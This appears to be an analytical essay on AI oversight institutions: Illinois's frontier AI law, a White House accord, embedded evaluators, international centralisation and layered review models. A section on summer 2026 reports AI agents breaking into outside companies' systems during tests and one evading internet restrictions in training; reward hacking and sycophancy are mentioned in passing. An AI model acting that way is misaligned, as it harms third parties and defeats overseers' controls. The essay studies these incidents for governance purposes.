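Illinois went further with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires independent audits. Similar laws in California and New York do not, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, also treats the audit as the main difference.

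The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2027, these large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. From 2028, they must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an independent auditor to check every year whether they comply.

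The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer can protect its secrets by requiring the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and by restricting copying and note-taking. The public and the state receive the report with the developer's redactions. The auditor therefore sees more than the officials who can go to court, but has no power over the company.

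A yearly audit is slow for a product that changes every few hours. The law does require a public report for each new or "substantially modified" model, but the developer's own plan explains how it decides which changes are substantial. A developer could easily treat each version of a continuously updated model as a small change. However, the law's count of computing operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a long series of updates could eventually bring a smaller model under the law.

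Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, covering deaths and injuries from stolen models or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident. OpenAI's sycophantic update and the reward hacking at Meta and Cursor would almost certainly have fallen outside this definition.

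Under the Illinois law, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest developer subject to the audit duty, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The European Commission could impose a €600 million fine on a developer with €20 billion in revenue. The Illinois law gives no official the power to halt a model because it is dangerous.

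Illinois is an odd example of polycentric governance. It joins other states in regulating frontier models but forbids its own cities and counties to do so. Developers can also satisfy the state's law by complying with a federal rule that Illinois recognises as equivalent. This avoids duplicated work, but a weakness in the federal rule would also weaken regulation in Illinois.

### A voluntary accord and evaluators on the inside

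The federal government has relied on agreements with companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to government testing of their models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had updated their 2024 agreements. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that in August officials showed companies a voluntary process for examining frontier models before release but did not plan to publish it. Companies outside the largest few were unhappy, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Keeping test questions secret can prevent developers from training on them, but officials are keeping the process secret too, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests are strict or whether every company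 faces the same ones.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The accord's text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control: monitoring of its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest.

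Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or a single testing method. This could produce useful variety if the six auditors worked differently and compared their findings. It could equally let each company pick the auditor and method that suit it. None of the four layers is an outside authority. The auditor can only report, and the board committee belongs to the company.

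CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to their first deadlines after signing the accord. They met officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim to" have the board committee meet by the same date. The companies face no penalty for missing these dates, but public deadlines make a failure easier to notice. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

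A related idea is to embed outside evaluators within AI companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for this, and Anthropic committed to it. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment. An evaluator who sits with the engineers could see a new reward signal before training begins, whereas a yearly auditor would probably learn about it long afterwards.

Working inside a company may also make evaluators too deferential to it. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside large banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim of Columbia University to review its supervision, and he found that its staff deferred too much to the banks. A company that invites evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave. Embedded evaluators would be better protected if they had an employer outside the company, a fixed term, and the right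 to publish or alert an authority without the company's permission.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Who sees the data | Speed | Power to stop the system | How a company could get around it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | The provider, and national authorities on request | Up to 15 working days to comply with an order | Yes | Assess itself and describe future changes broadly | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
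| European Commission, general-purpose models | The developer, and the Commission on request | No fixed time | Yes | Reveal only what the Commission asks about | In force since August 2026 |
| FDA change control plans | The maker, while the FDA reviews the plan | Immediate for planned changes | Yes, by recall | Test on records that the device has distorted | In use |
| Regulatory market | A licensed private regulator | Depends on the regulator | Depends on the licence | Choose a lenient regulator | Proposal |
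| California | An auditor, if the developer hires one | No set pace | No | Do without an audit | Criteria due by 2028, register by 2029 |
| Illinois | An auditor, with a redacted report to the state | 72 hours for incidents, a year for audits | No | Treat updates as minor | First filings due in January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | The company and its chosen auditor | The company decides | Only the company's own | Miss the deadlines | First deadlines at the end of December |

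The faults each design could catch depend largely on its speed. A fault like Composer's broken tool calls could appear and disappear between yearly audits. An audit might catch a slow loss of users' independence if someone had asked the auditor to look for it.

### One world body or many?

National laws stop at borders, but a model can serve users everywhere. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked at how other international institutions had fared. They treated centralisation as a matter of degree, with trade highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO) and environmental policy spread over hundreds of agreements.

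The first argument for a central body is that it would have more power. A strong institution can influence decisions outside its own subject, as when negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures because they feared conflict with WTO rules. In a weaker, scattered system, institutions can work against each other. Replacing CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons solved one treaty's problem but worsened another's, and no body had the authority to settle the conflict early. A single institution is also cheaper to take part in, since a poor country or a small charity can't send experts to dozens of meetings.

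One argument against centralisation is that it can be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The round of talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38% cut. The later talks also covered many more subjects, so the number of parties probably doesn't explain the whole delay. Still, a treaty on AI that took seven years to negotiate would be several generations of models out of date from the start.

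Central institutions can also be brittle. Lobbyists need to capture only one body, and a public failure could discredit later attempts. Cihon and colleagues add that scattered institutions are also vulnerable to capture, because the richest parties can afford to attend every forum. They suggest expiry dates and regular renegotiation to keep a central body flexible.

International agreements also involve a trade-off between breadth and depth, because strict terms deter the countries whose participation matters most, while terms weak enough to attract them change little. Cihon and colleagues expected this trade-off to be especially hard for AI, since the leading states have often resisted international rules on security. Those states might accept at least some limits through separate agreements on narrower subjects.

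They concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be better than fragmentation, but a badly designed one that nobody could replace might be worse. Meanwhile, researchers should watch whether the scattered institutions organise themselves.

Later writers have partly taken up that task. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) refers to databases of over 200 American laws and regulations and over 1,400 international standards related to AI, and describes the landscape as "increasingly fragmented and convoluted". Companies don't know which rules to follow or which auditors to hire. This suggests that the institutions had not organised themselves well by late 2025, although a count of documents doesn't show how many of them conflict. Faveri and colleagues, whose work Google's charitable arm funded, don't call for a world regulator.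 They want separate sets of rules to use the same definitions, and tests done under one set to be accepted under the others.

*Global AI governance* (Huw Roberts and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that rivalry between states makes a powerful new institution unlikely, and that it is better to strengthen existing bodies and the links between them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more ambitious scheme, in which an international organisation would certify countries whose own regulators met a minimum standard, and members would refuse to import products that used AI from uncertified countries. Like the trade limits in the Montreal Protocol, this would make staying outside expensive. The scheme needs a large enough group of early members, and it would be harder to enforce than the Protocol because customs officers can inspect a refrigerator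 more easily than they can trace which model helped to write a piece of software.

### Who acted in the summer of 2026?

In several incidents between July and September 2026, AI agents went beyond their limits during testing and training. These incidents are a partial test of these institutions. They offer little evidence about recommenders or sycophantic chatbots because deployment feedback didn't cause them, but they do show who noticed a fault in a frontier model, who investigated it and who could stop the work.

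In July a large group of OpenAI's agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. In August OpenAI and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, each published findings. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

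Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April. It later halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training. In September an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused much of the other work on its most capable models. It also shelved a planned release, according to the Wall Street Journal.

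Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, which supports the argument that those harmed by a fault may notice it first. But Hugging Face could not inspect OpenAI's systems to find the cause. Independent investigators could explain much more, but they needed OpenAI's records to do so.

The power to stop was much more concentrated. Each company stopped its own work and decided when to resume. American officials opened inquiries, including one by the Federal Trade Commission, but none of the reported pauses came from a government order. No American authority had a clear legal power to halt a training run on safety grounds, so the absence of orders doesn't show that an outside authority would have failed. The pauses also don't show that voluntary action is enough, because the companies paused after incidents that had become public or that they chose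 to disclose, and nobody knows how they would behave if a rival were about to overtake them.

Existing laws might not have changed the outcome. The July attack caused no reported deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. Under the Illinois definition, OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The AI Act mainly concerns models on the European market, so it is less certain to cover a model in an internal test. A duty to report any unauthorised access to an outside computer, whether or not anyone was hurt, would have covered both companies' incidents.

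### A central floor with varied overseers

In many proposals, a central authority sets a minimum standard for severe harms and can halt a system. Auditors, hospitals, cities and research groups under it watch for different faults and can set stricter rules for their own use. To work, this arrangement must clearly separate reporting a problem from deciding how to respond.

The five overseers described earlier each have a 60% chance of noticing a dangerous model and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe one. Suppose any of them can trigger a short hold on an update, and a central authority reviews every hold. Suppose also that this review, with more time and full access, confirms 90% of the real dangers and wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms.

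| Arrangement | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One authority that screens everything | 60% | 5% |
| Any one of five overseers | 99% | 23% |
| Any one of five can hold, then a central review | 89% | 2% |

The combination does better than the single authority on both counts, but the improvement comes from the quality of the review. If the central body were no better than each overseer, flagging 60% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, the arrangement would stop 59% of dangerous models, no more than the authority could stop alone. The calculation assumes that the overseers judge independently. It counts only lasting stops, and 23% of safe models would still be held briefly.

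At Cursor's fastest pace, that would mean almost 400 holds a year. Change control plans could reduce the number. If 98% of updates stayed within a plan the authority had approved, only 35 versions a year would need full screening, and about 8 safe ones would be held. The overseers would still need to monitor the rest, since a plan can fail to cover a fault that nobody foresaw.

The rules must also cover what happens when the central authority is slow to decide on a hold. If holds expire automatically, a company can wait out an overworked authority. If they last until the authority decides, a few careless overseers, or a competitor working through one of them, can block useful products for months. A short hold that the authority can renew once, with published reasons, limits both problems without removing them.

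An authority can halt a system in several ways. It can freeze updates, which leaves the current fault in place. It can restore an older version, which helps only if the developer has kept one that still works. It can also switch the system off, which may hurt the people who rely on it. The authority needs all of these options, and hospitals and other important users need a way to manage without the system. Otherwise everyone will expect the authority to back down. For the most dangerous abilities, the central check has to come before release, since nobody can recall downloaded weights.

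Another weak point is that in Illinois and under the accord, each company picks and pays its own auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much this matters. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random to one group of factories, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it is unclear which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to recheck than a chatbot's behaviour. But an AI authority could adopt all of these changes at little cost, and auditors could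 still use different methods.

Supporters of local control object that a minimum standard tends to become a maximum, because companies prefer one rule and can ask the central government to forbid stricter ones, as Illinois has done to its cities. A mixed design then loses its variety. The law that sets the minimum could protect the right to set stricter rules, though this brings back the duplicated work that Faveri and colleagues describe.

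People who fear catastrophe object that local rules distract a central authority from the one job that matters, which is judging dangerous models. If its budget is small, the authority might spend its time accrediting auditors and settling disputes, and have too few engineers left when it has to judge a model within days. Putting these jobs in separate offices would help, but it would cost more.

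The boundary between severe harms and everything else will also move. Excessive agreement looks like a matter of taste in a cooking assistant but a danger in a chatbot that talks to people in crisis. A central authority that can extend its own list of severe harms may gradually take over the whole field, but if only a legislature can extend the list, it may lag years behind the systems.

A global version would be harder still. *The Digital Gorilla* bases its federal design on separated powers and civil liberties, and acknowledges that these require a liberal-democratic state. Its checks and balances would have little effect in a country where the ruling party controls the courts, the regulator and the largest developer. Other countries could keep that developer's products out of their markets, but they couldn't stop a model running on servers in the developer's home country.
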